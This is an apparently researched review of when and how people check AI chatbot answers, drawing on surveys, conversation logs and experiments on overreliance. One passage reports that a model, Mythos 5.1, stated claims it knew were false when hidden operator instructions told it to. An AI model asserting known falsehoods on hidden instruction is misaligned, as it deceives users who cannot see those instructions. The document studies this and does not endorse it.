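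AI systems also still invent references. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent law firms were still filing court documents with hallucinated content in April 2026. Web search seems to change the problem more than it removes it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes STORM, an academic system that writes reports from web sources. About 85% of its citations were sound, and most of the rest involved bad paraphrasing or conclusions that the sources didn't support. Few were to sources that did not exist.

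False premises are a problem even for some recent models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming requests that were impossible or that named things that don't exist. In 66% of their failures, the models confidently made something up. The three models with the lowest error rates mentioned a problem before going ahead anyway in 29% of their failures, compared with 4% for the two oldest models, so a caveat near the top of a long answer deserves attention. The parent's legal premise may be riskier than a mistake about code, since code that calls something nonexistent usually fails when someone runs it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* predicts that the most likely bad outcome for people without a lawyer is probably that a model builds on their mistaken legal premise, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

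*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports experiments with seven models in which attaching a citation to a claim in the question also increased hallucination on average, whether the citation was real or invented. Every model hallucinated most when a true claim had an invented citation. In some other conditions, an invented citation made a few of the models more accurate, perhaps because it prompted more caution. If the parent wants a second chatbot's opinion on the 42%, she should probably leave out the names Hartley and Osei.

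Outdated facts were a frequent problem in AI answers about news in 2025. In the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed four assistants and found major accuracy problems, including outdated information and made-up details, in 20% of answers. Chatbots now search the web more often, which should help with recent events. But a search can still return an old page, and a fact recalled from training comes without a date.

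Merged sources are harder to spot because an average of two findings looks like the result of a single study. The parent's 42% would be a fair summary if the two studies measured the same thing and were equally good. If one covered roads with speed bumps and the other covered roads with only signs, the average would not describe either kind of road.

Some other failures have become much less common. OpenAI tested what models do when a task needs web search but the search tool is broken. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the problem one tenth as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors on conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. It chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often Astra errs in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is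 less sycophantic than its predecessors and misreports the contents of files and earlier messages significantly less.

Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to make claims it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when hidden instructions told it to and it judged the harm to be low. Companies that build products on a model write such instructions, and their customers usually can't see them. A user of a shop's chatbot might therefore double-check claims that suit the shop.

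### When half-knowledge misleads

A chatbot's training data doesn't include the whole internet, because developers filter the data and it ends at a cutoff date. The model also doesn't look facts up in that data when it answers, and it can get the contents of a page wrong even if the page was in the data. Even a chatbot that searches the web uses only the few pages its search returns. Some survey respondents give beliefs like "a chatbot is reliable because it has the whole internet" as a reason not to check its answers.

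A user who knows only that chatbots predict the next word may wrongly conclude that they can't reason, and so reject good answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked chatbots in 2025 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", several got it wrong, with answers as high as seven. Failures like this might stop a user from ever trusting a chatbot with mathematics, even though OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. A high score on that test doesn't mean that a model will give the right date for a council vote, because it can't work out the date by reasoning.

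A user who has learned to look for links may also stop checking once she sees one. The parent would still need to read the linked page to check the 42%, and the sentence about the council has no link. If she has only a few minutes, she might start with the law and the council vote, since official pages can probably settle both quickly and she would look foolish if she got either wrong at the meeting.

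### How researchers measure AI literacy

A 2024 review cited in *GLAT* found thirteen self-rating scales for AI literacy and only three tests with right answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool*, used a typical self-rating scale with 936 students in China. Students rated 16 statements, such as "I critically evaluate the accuracy of generative AI-generated content", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other statements were about adjusting prompts and knowing what one needs to learn before turning to AI.

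Such scales are quick to use and measure confidence, which may itself affect whether people check. But a student who thinks rereading an answer counts as critical evaluation can honestly choose 5. The statement also describes scrutiny, so it overlaps with the behavior researchers want to explain. Du's question about using AI content cautiously had the same problem.

*GLAT* uses 20 multiple-choice questions instead. In one, the student must choose the best description of a large language model. The right answer is that it predicts the next word from the words before it, and one wrong answer is that it analyses and summarises web content. *GLAT* bases its wrong answers on common misconceptions, so this question can identify people who think a chatbot is simply a search engine. In another question, a chatbot has summarised a research paper on children's screen time, and the student must choose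 what to do next. The options include accepting the summary, asking the chatbot for more details, comparing the summary with one from a second AI, and comparing it with the paper.

Four options leave room for lucky guesses. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), a study that used *GLAT*, corrects for this with the number of wrong answers. The usual formula is

corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

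where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. A student with 14 right and 6 wrong gets 14 − 6/3, or 12. Someone who guesses throughout would on average get 5 right and 15 wrong, which comes to 0. This removes the reward for blind guessing that Kalai and colleagues complain about in tests of AI models.

A test like this can still miss what matters for checking. The screen-time question reminds students that they can check, which a real chatbot answer usually doesn't do. A student can pick "compare it with the paper" in the test and never open a paper at home. The total score also mixes different kinds of knowledge, so two students with the same score may differ in the knowledge that would have helped the parent. Only four of the 20 questions come under evaluating and creating AI content, and one of those is about fake video, while others cover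 copyright or what a "token" is.

AI literacy tests also go out of date. One *GLAT* question is whether a language model is unlikely to summarise the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. In 2024 a well-informed student would have said yes, because of the knowledge cutoff. Today the answer depends on whether the chatbot searches the web, so a student who knows more about current models might lose the point.

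## When do people check AI answers, and why?

Most Americans who use generative AI say they check its answers at least some of the time. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, using an open-ended question about whether, why and how they checked AI results. Of the 890 usable replies, 75% described checking at least sometimes (including 13% always), and 24% described checking rarely or never.

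These replies are weak evidence of how much people check. In 28% of them, the person just said yes, which could mean looking up one answer last month or every answer. People also decided for themselves what counted as checking, and some meant reading the text over for grammar or tone. Only 25% of the replies mentioned comparing the answer with another source, though other people may have done so without saying it.

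A survey from the same month had different results. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly how often they took each of seven steps to check its answers, such as looking something up online or asking a friend. About 95% verified answers some of the time, 39 people never did, and only 14 people (1.4%) always did. The gap between 13% and 1.4% probably comes from how the questions were asked, since it is easier to write "I always check" than to report always taking a specific step. The list may also have reminded people of checks they had forgotten, and the survey left out people who rarely use AI.

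People who say they "always" check AI answers may also mean that they always check certain kinds of content. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verify factual content, 52% said this of numbers, and 48% said it of work-related output.

### Reasons for checking and not checking

The table sorts the main reasons that people gave Kelley and colleagues.

| Reason | What people said | What it mainly concerns |
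|---|---|---|
| Stakes | They check work that goes to a client, but not answers they want for entertainment | Motivation |
| Suspicion | They check when an answer looks absurd or contradicts what they know | Knowledge, mostly of the subject |
| Trust | They check because AI has given them false references, or don't check because "it has access to the entire internet" | Knowledge of AI, accurate or not |
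| Time | They use AI to be quick, and checking is an extra step | Motivation, and skill at checking |
| Laziness | One person had never checked "out of laziness" | Motivation |

In the shopkeeper's inequality, stakes are part of L, the loss from an error. Someone who uses a chatbot only for fun may have little to lose, but may still check carefully when it matters. Laziness is closer to generally low epistemic motivation. Time is part of c, the cost of checking, but people who say that checking takes too long may mean either that they dislike the effort or that they don't know a quick way to do it. Teaching would help only the second group, and some respondents asked for advice on checking quickly.

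Trust affects p, the user's estimate of the chance of an error. Some respondents checked answers at first and stopped after they kept turning out to be right. That is reasonable if they keep asking similar questions, but less reasonable if they checked answers about recipes and now ask about tax. Knowing more about AI could correct trust based on the belief that the chatbot can draw on the whole internet.

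Rules can also make people check AI answers, though people may check less than the rules require. One respondent's employer required staff to check every AI response, but the respondent described using another tool to check the ones that seemed suspect.

Warren and colleagues instead had people choose from a list of motives. The most common choice was wanting accurate information for oneself (58.5%), followed by wanting to be accurate before sharing information (52.2%), and 38.9% chose high stakes. The top motive is close to the definition of epistemic motivation, but choosing it also makes people look good.

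About 95% of people in that survey were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an AI answer's accuracy. On average, they slightly disagreed that they were unsure how to verify one (2.70 on a five-point scale). This confidence is weak evidence of skill, because people who don't know that an AI answer's links may not support its claims won't know to check for that problem.

An earlier survey of people who use AI at work, cited by Kelley and colleagues, comes closer to comparing motivation with ability. Its 319 participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. The odds of reporting critical thinking were about 1.7 times as high for each standard deviation increase in people's tendency to reflect on their work. The odds were about 1.4 times as high for each extra point, on a five-point scale, in people's confidence in their own ability to evaluate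 the AI's output, and half as high for each extra point in their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task.

That pattern fits the idea that both willingness and ability matter. But the analysis added their effects together, so it could not show whether the effect of one depends on the other. "Critical thinking" also included activities such as writing a better prompt, and the survey did not establish whether people caught any errors. Participants mentioned obstacles including lack of time, trust in the AI, and not knowing how to improve its output.

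### Familiarity, trust and mistakes

Kelley and colleagues found that people who called themselves very familiar with generative AI were more likely than people unfamiliar with it to think that it often makes mistakes (2.64 times the odds), but also more likely to trust its results highly (2.34 times the odds). These ratios compare odds, not percentages. If 20% of unfamiliar people thought mistakes were frequent, for example, 2.64 times the odds would mean that about 40% of very familiar people did.

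Both findings can be true because regular users may see many mistakes but even more good answers. The very familiar group may also include both impressed and wary people. The estimate for trust is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 5.24. Attitudes mattered far more, as people who found AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of high trust compared with people who did not find it useful.

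Respondents rated their own familiarity, and the analysis did not examine whether it was related to checking. Knowing that AI makes mistakes probably can't explain who checks, because 70% of all respondents thought it makes mistakes at least sometimes.

### Errors that look right

In the same survey, 11% of replies about checking said the person checks when something looks suspicious. Checking this way saves time and catches some errors, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people may skip checking when the only errors are hard to spot.

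Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and 4 of these look odd while 6 look fine. A user who checks only odd-looking answers can catch at most 4 of the 10 errors. If a better model makes only 5 errors, and 1 of them looks odd, she can catch at most 1. She accepts fewer wrong answers overall, but she misses at least 80% of the errors instead of at least 60%. Her method may still seem to work perfectly, because she never finds out about the errors she didn't check.

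*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes doubts about how an answer looks from doubts about the kind of content it contains, such as figures, citations or medical guidance. For example, a user who knows that chatbots often get citations wrong may check a citation even if it looks normal.

Their review found no experiment that compared different kinds of content, so the studies it covered could not show that people scrutinise error-prone kinds more. Warren and colleagues later made such a comparison, showing 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People were more sceptical of the medical answers, but the experiment measured their opinions of the answers, not whether they checked them. They may also have been wary of medical answers because an error could hurt someone, rather than because they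 thought an error was more likely.

### What people do in real conversations

People may misremember or exaggerate how much they check AI answers, and logged conversations avoid this problem. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to donate. In about three quarters of the pairs, the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's message was a relevant reply. In 28.7% of those, the user asked for support for the answer, asked whether it was right, or disputed it.

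This is consistent with the survey's 75%, which is a share of people rather than of answers. If 75% of people each questioned 38% of the answers they received, the overall rate would be about 28.7%. The two figures also measure different behaviour. Survey respondents often said they check with a search engine, which a chatbot log doesn't record, so a person who looks up an answer and continues the chat without mentioning it counts as accepting it. Asking "Are you sure?" counts as scrutiny, even though it isn't verification.

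An AI model sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with about 90% of those it labelled as scrutiny, but nobody measured how many cases of scrutiny the model missed.

Scrutiny was concentrated in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny rates of about 71% or more. These high-scrutiny conversations were more common when people sought technical help (14%) or information (12%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%). People have an obvious reason to object when code doesn't run, but a false sentence in an essay causes no immediate trouble.

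Biswas and Lin found that the wording of an answer barely predicted what the user would do next. Predictions based on features such as expressions of uncertainty, links and appeals to experts scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.59. Answers that expressed uncertainty received only slightly more questions and objections.

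One reason people don't check AI answers more often may be that most answers gave them no link to click. About 32% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written-out link in the released records. Those records extend only to 2025 and may omit sources that users saw. A user who wanted to check a claim that "research shows" something would usually have had to find the research herself, which makes checking harder.

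Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude was producing work such as a document, app or code, people gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in the conversation. Anthropic suggests that people may check less because polished work looks finished. It also notes that they may have tested the work elsewhere, for example by running the code, and that accuracy may matter less for tasks like web page design.

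### Highlighting doubtful content

Experiments can show more clearly how the form of an answer affects scrutiny. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) showed 90 people pairs of cars and asked them to choose the better one in each pair for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length. Some people used a traditional search engine and the rest used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model.

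On four easy comparisons, the AI users and the search engine users both chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Across the experiment, the AI users took about half as long. On the last comparison, which included a car whose cargo space the AI tended to get wrong, 93% of the search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users. Of the 51 AI users, 30 asked a single question and followed the answer, which was wrong for 23 of them. The AI users still rated their tool as reliable as the search engine users rated theirs, so most of them probably felt no need to check.

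In a second experiment, all 120 participants used an AI search tool. For one group, the tool coloured numbers in its answers red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. For another group, it also coloured the more probable numbers green. A third group saw no colours. On the hard comparison, 26% chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green.

Most of the improvement came from people asking the AI again. In the groups with colours, 24 people began an easy comparison by asking the AI to compare the two cars directly, and 5 of them asked a useful follow-up question. On the hard comparison, 15 of 31 did. In the group without colours, only 2 of 19 did on either comparison. The red marks therefore made people feel more need to check where checking was useful, without reducing the effort each check took.

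The effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary chatbot. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the hard comparison, so asking again was likely to produce the right answer. This made d, the chance that a check finds the error, unusually high. An ordinary chatbot may repeat its mistake, and it can also give a wrong number a high probability, which would turn the number green.

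A sign of confidence can make checking seem unnecessary. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In their experiment, labels showing confidence or sources had small effects on what people thought of an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

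General warnings are easier to add than highlighting, but they seem to have less effect. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Most people already believe this, and the notice doesn't identify which answer to doubt. The people surveyed by Kelley and colleagues disliked reminders that AI makes mistakes but responded well to advice to double-check.

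### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested two common features of chatbot answers, explanations and clickable sources. They asked 308 US adults eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, though participants didn't know this. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves.

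The table counts an answer as accepted if the participant's final answer matched Theta's.

| Theta's answer came with | Overreliance | Underreliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 78.2% | 32.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation only | 82.8% | 21.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources only | 68.2% | 26.6% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 20.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and feel less need for more information. When a wrong answer came with neither feature, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation.

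Showing sources with AI answers led people to accept fewer wrong answers and somewhat more right ones. Blanchard and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of checking, because a link makes checking easier while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the reduction in overreliance on wrong answers.

Sources can't have helped only by making answers easier to check, because people opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, 37% of those who opened a source answered correctly, against 24% of those who had sources but opened none. Those who opened a source also spent about a minute longer on the question. They may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Of those who opened a source, 63% still gave the wrong answer, although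 Kim and colleagues found the sources relevant and generally accurate.

People checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. When an answer came with sources but no explanation, they opened a source for 28% of each. This may be because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. Without explanations or sources, people accepted 78% of the wrong answers but only 67% of the right ones. They would probably accept fewer wrong answers on ordinary questions.

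Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share roughly half. A contradiction gives people a reason to doubt an answer without opening anything, but they still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

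People differed greatly in how often they opened sources. Each of the 308 participants saw four answers with sources; 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened one every time. If everyone had had the same 26% chance of clicking each time, only about 93 people would never have clicked and one or two would have clicked every time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment that logged which websites people visited, also found that a person's tendency to verify mattered most. We can't tell from the clicks alone whether the 45 people who always clicked were more motivated, knew more about AI or were just in the habit of opening links.

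## Do people who are more willing to think catch more AI errors?

People high in need for cognition, who seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, tend to do better when an AI answer is wrong. But part of their advantage comes from asking the AI less often rather than scrutinising its answers. To separate the two, researchers have planted wrong answers and recorded who asked the AI and who accepted what it said.

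Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. Everyone tried seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a cup and a saucer cost $11 together, and the cup costs $10 more than the saucer. The saucer costs 50 cents, but most people first think it costs $1, which would make the cup $11 and the pair $12.

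A chatbot built on GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and people could ask it for help or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation each time. People then typed in any answer they chose.

In the first experiment, 121 people without an assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people with one solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people didn't ask the assistant. When they did ask, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. People with the assistant were more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), although it was wrong about half the time.

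### Asking less or scrutinising more

The table shows how four traits were related to what people did in the first experiment. Each number is what the odds are multiplied by for a person one standard deviation higher in the trait, so 1 means no change. A question mark means the result could easily be chance.

| Trait | Asking the assistant | Following it after asking | Solving the puzzle when it was wrong |
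|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (?) | 1.86 |
| Need for closure | 0.96 (?) | 2.11 | 0.84 (?) |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Reasoning ability, on a two-minute test | 0.70 (?) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

People higher in need for cognition solved more of the puzzles on which the assistant was wrong, and they asked it less often. Once people asked, need for cognition did not reliably predict whether they followed a wrong answer (p = .41).

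People who are more willing to think may adopt fewer AI errors largely because they ask the AI less often. The average participant asked on 52.8% of the puzzles with a planted wrong answer and followed that answer 79.8% of the time after asking. This means they adopted the error on about 42% of these puzzles. Someone with 0.65 times the odds of asking would ask on about 42% of them and, if she followed wrong answers as often as average, would adopt the error on only about 34%. She might also be better at puzzles.

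The first experiment doesn't rule out that people who are more willing to think scrutinise better, though. The 95% confidence interval for following runs from 0.36 to 1.51, which is consistent with anything from a large reduction to a moderate increase. In the second experiment, the link with following was again in the expected direction but not statistically significant (p = .16). The same was true of the link with asking less (p = .10).

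Shaw and Nave found a clearer difference when they combined all three experiments. For cases in which someone asked the AI and got a wrong answer, they compared following the answer with rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The odds of following were 0.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. On average, people followed the wrong answer in about 79% of these cases, so someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition would follow it in about 63%.

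This comparison leaves out people who rejected the wrong answer but still failed to solve the puzzle, so it measures puzzle-solving skill as well as willingness to doubt the assistant. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, describes people who enjoy thinking and reason well as "more likely to notice when something is off". The two traits were only weakly related in the first experiment, and there is stronger evidence that people who reason well reject wrong answers than that people who enjoy thinking do.

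The difference between avoiding AI and scrutinising it matters more when the AI is usually right. In the second experiment, among people with no time limit, those who asked the assistant at least twice solved 80.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. That averages about 50%, close to the 51.5% for people who asked once or never. If the assistant had been right 95% of the time and people had used it the same way, the first group would have solved 77%. By avoiding it, the second group would have left another quarter of the puzzles unsolved, whereas good scrutiny would have kept the benefit and removed some of the errors.

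Need for closure, the desire for a quick and definite answer, had a different pattern. People high in it asked the AI about as often as everyone else but had 2.11 times the odds of following its answer. This fits the idea that they settle on an early answer and then stop considering others. The result is fragile, because Shaw and Nave measured need for closure only in the first experiment, and a p-value of .036 is weak evidence when the study tested several traits against several outcomes.

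### Designs that make people think

An older experiment tested whether software could make up for a lack of willingness to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time.

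Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance by making people click to see the suggestion, decide for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of people who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. Without AI, 49% picked the right ingredient for the same meals. Across all the meals, forcing did not significantly affect performance.

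Buçinca and colleagues then split people at the median score on a four-question measure of need for cognition. The table shows which ingredient people picked when the AI was wrong. The percentages are adjusted averages, so the rows don't add up to exactly 100.

| Need for cognition | Design | Followed the AI | Right ingredient | Other wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Ordinary | 77% | 8% | 16% |
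| High | Forcing | 57% | 29% | 15% |
| Low | Ordinary | 50% | 9% | 38% |
| Low | Forcing | 37% | 26% | 39% |

With the ordinary designs, people high in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often than people low in it, and were no better at finding the right ingredient. The low group made more mistakes of their own, perhaps because some of them paid little attention to the meal or the AI. So a group that follows fewer wrong answers is not necessarily checking them more carefully.

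Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly helped people high in need for cognition. The results fit this best for complete answers, which required choosing both the right ingredient to replace and the best replacement. With forcing, correct complete answers rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to about 6% in the low group, and only the first increase was statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient, 21 and 17 percentage points. The analysis tested each group separately, and a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ.

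People who were more willing to think also preferred the ordinary designs to the ones that forced them to think, and they trusted the AI less when using the forcing designs.

Newer results are mixed too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with an AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. They measured need for cognition in three of their four experiments. People who scored one standard deviation higher changed their minds 3.9 percentage points less often, though this result was borderline after correcting for the number of traits tested. People who rated themselves more expert in the subject gave more accurate answers before the discussion but were no harder to persuade.

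Jones and colleagues suggest that willingness to think carefully may protect people from AI errors better than expertise does. But their analysis combined right and wrong advice, so some of the resistance they measured may have been to good advice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested cognitive forcing designs in AI-assisted writing by having people judge whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. Overreliance was lowest with a design called Assumptions and highest with one called WhatIf. People higher in actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were less accurate, with 0.72 times the odds of a correct judgement. This trait is different from need for cognition, but it is also supposed to help people evaluate claims.

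### Time pressure

Time pressure matters as well as traits. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, about half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the AI assistant, and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it.

The time limit didn't make people ask more often, and they followed wrong answers at about the same rate (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without). Its main effect was that people who rejected a wrong answer found the right one less often. In the combined analysis, the share of wrong answers that people replaced with the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%. The share they rejected without finding the right one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Hurried people could still doubt the assistant but had no time to work out the answer. Outside the laboratory, someone in that position can often leave the claim out,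 as the teacher could have dropped her quiz question.

An experiment on AI advice in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that people relied more on the advice under time pressure. It measured how far 28 people moved from their own estimate towards the AI's, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The average rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. Following good advice raises this measure as well as following bad advice, so the increase isn't necessarily overreliance.

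### Pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave tried to raise motivation in their third experiment. About half of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The rest got neither the money nor the feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong answers after asking | 20.0% | 42.3% |
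| Followed right answers after asking | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Solved the puzzle, assistant wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle, assistant right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Solved the puzzle, no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

With pay and feedback, people judged the assistant's answers better, rejecting more wrong ones and accepting slightly more right ones. But they still followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the assistant was wrong, well below the 64.2% they solved without it.

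The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from motivation. Money gives people a reason to make an effort. Feedback may do so too, but people also learn from it that the assistant makes mistakes, which is knowledge about the AI. A participant who learned on the second puzzle that the assistant had misled her would have good reason to doubt it on the third, whether or not she cared about the $0.20.

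Feedback can have a large effect even when people aren't paid for accuracy. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had five conversations with an adviser. In the last, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a question they had already answered correctly and with confidence. When people had received feedback after each conversation, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 67% of them, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the previously right adviser persuaded 38% and the previously wrong one 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

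However, learning that an adviser is unreliable doesn't always stop people from following it. In another of these experiments, people who had received feedback rated the consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed it 61% of the time on a final question they had been unsure about.

Pay without feedback has a smaller effect. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI was nearly always wrong, and people could decline to answer. In three of the experiments, some people gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one.

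When people could choose whether to ask the AI for advice, pay reduced the average number of times they asked, from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, so nobody could avoid seeing it, and pay still doubled accuracy from 7% to 14%. Motivation must therefore have changed what some people did with the advice, not just whether they asked for it.

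Even so, people without AI got 27% right in that experiment, with or without pay. Pay also did little to make people admit ignorance. Among people who saw advice, it raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 1% to 7%, compared with 35% for unpaid people who saw no advice. A reward larger than ten cents might have done more.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that bonuses for accuracy neither significantly raised the overall accuracy of raters with AI assistance nor reduced their overreliance. Raters without assistance did improve on the examples that the AI got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%, which suggests that the bonus made them try harder. In the maze experiment described earlier, however, a larger reward reduced overreliance. One difference may be that people could see from a maze whether the AI's route worked.

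It also matters what the pay rewards. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out when a person who cares only about payoffs would accept an AI's answer instead of solving the task alone. She accepts if

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ/(γ + β)

where P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that each is right, γ is the reward for a right answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one and λ is the cost of the effort. If a right answer earns 10 pence, a wrong one costs 10 pence and the effort feels like a cost of 2 pence, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85% of the time alone should then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 75% of the time. If the stakes were ten times higher, she should accept it only if the AI was right at least 84% of the time.

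In a study of 180 people labelling distorted photographs, Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for working without the AI. The bonus reduced overreliance and improved results when it applied only to photographs on which the AI had low confidence. When it applied to every photograph, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. Paying people to think for themselves may therefore work best when the payment is limited to the answers most likely to be wrong.

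### Stakes and accountability

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes made people rely more on AI answers that were worse than their own, whereas the formula implies that they should rely on them less. 52 people looked at images of invented creatures and decided whether each had a disease, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of 40 images. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, it was life-threatening, and the bonus was £4.50 but required higher accuracy.

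People in the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than those in the low-stakes group, but they were no more accurate and followed wrong AI advice more often. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis when the AI disagreed, but judging by the estimates, extra time made almost no difference to this in the high-stakes group. Johnson suggests that the images were so hard that people doubted their own judgement and, under pressure, deferred to the AI.

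The study was small, and the two groups rated the task as similarly important, so the higher stakes may not have made people care more. Still, the result suggests that effort helps only if people have some way to tell who is right. Otherwise, looking at an unfamiliar image for longer may just make them less sure.

Having to answer to others for a decision is another possible source of motivation. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick from 2000, long before today's chatbots, in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced the errors they made by following automated advice.

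Recent evidence comes mainly from interviews. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, workers described checking AI output because a client or colleague might challenge it. A sales and marketing lead looked for sources even when the output seemed right, to "defend what it has outputted". This checking involves outside evidence, unlike most of the behaviour in the experiments, but interviews can't show how many errors it caught.

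### Puzzles and ordinary questions

Because Shaw and Nave's puzzles required no knowledge of AI, they probably make willingness to think look more useful than it would be for checking facts. A puzzle about a cup and a saucer contains everything a person needs to find the error, but finding many chatbot errors takes outside information. For example, thinking harder would not have told the parent whether the Hartley and Osei study existed.

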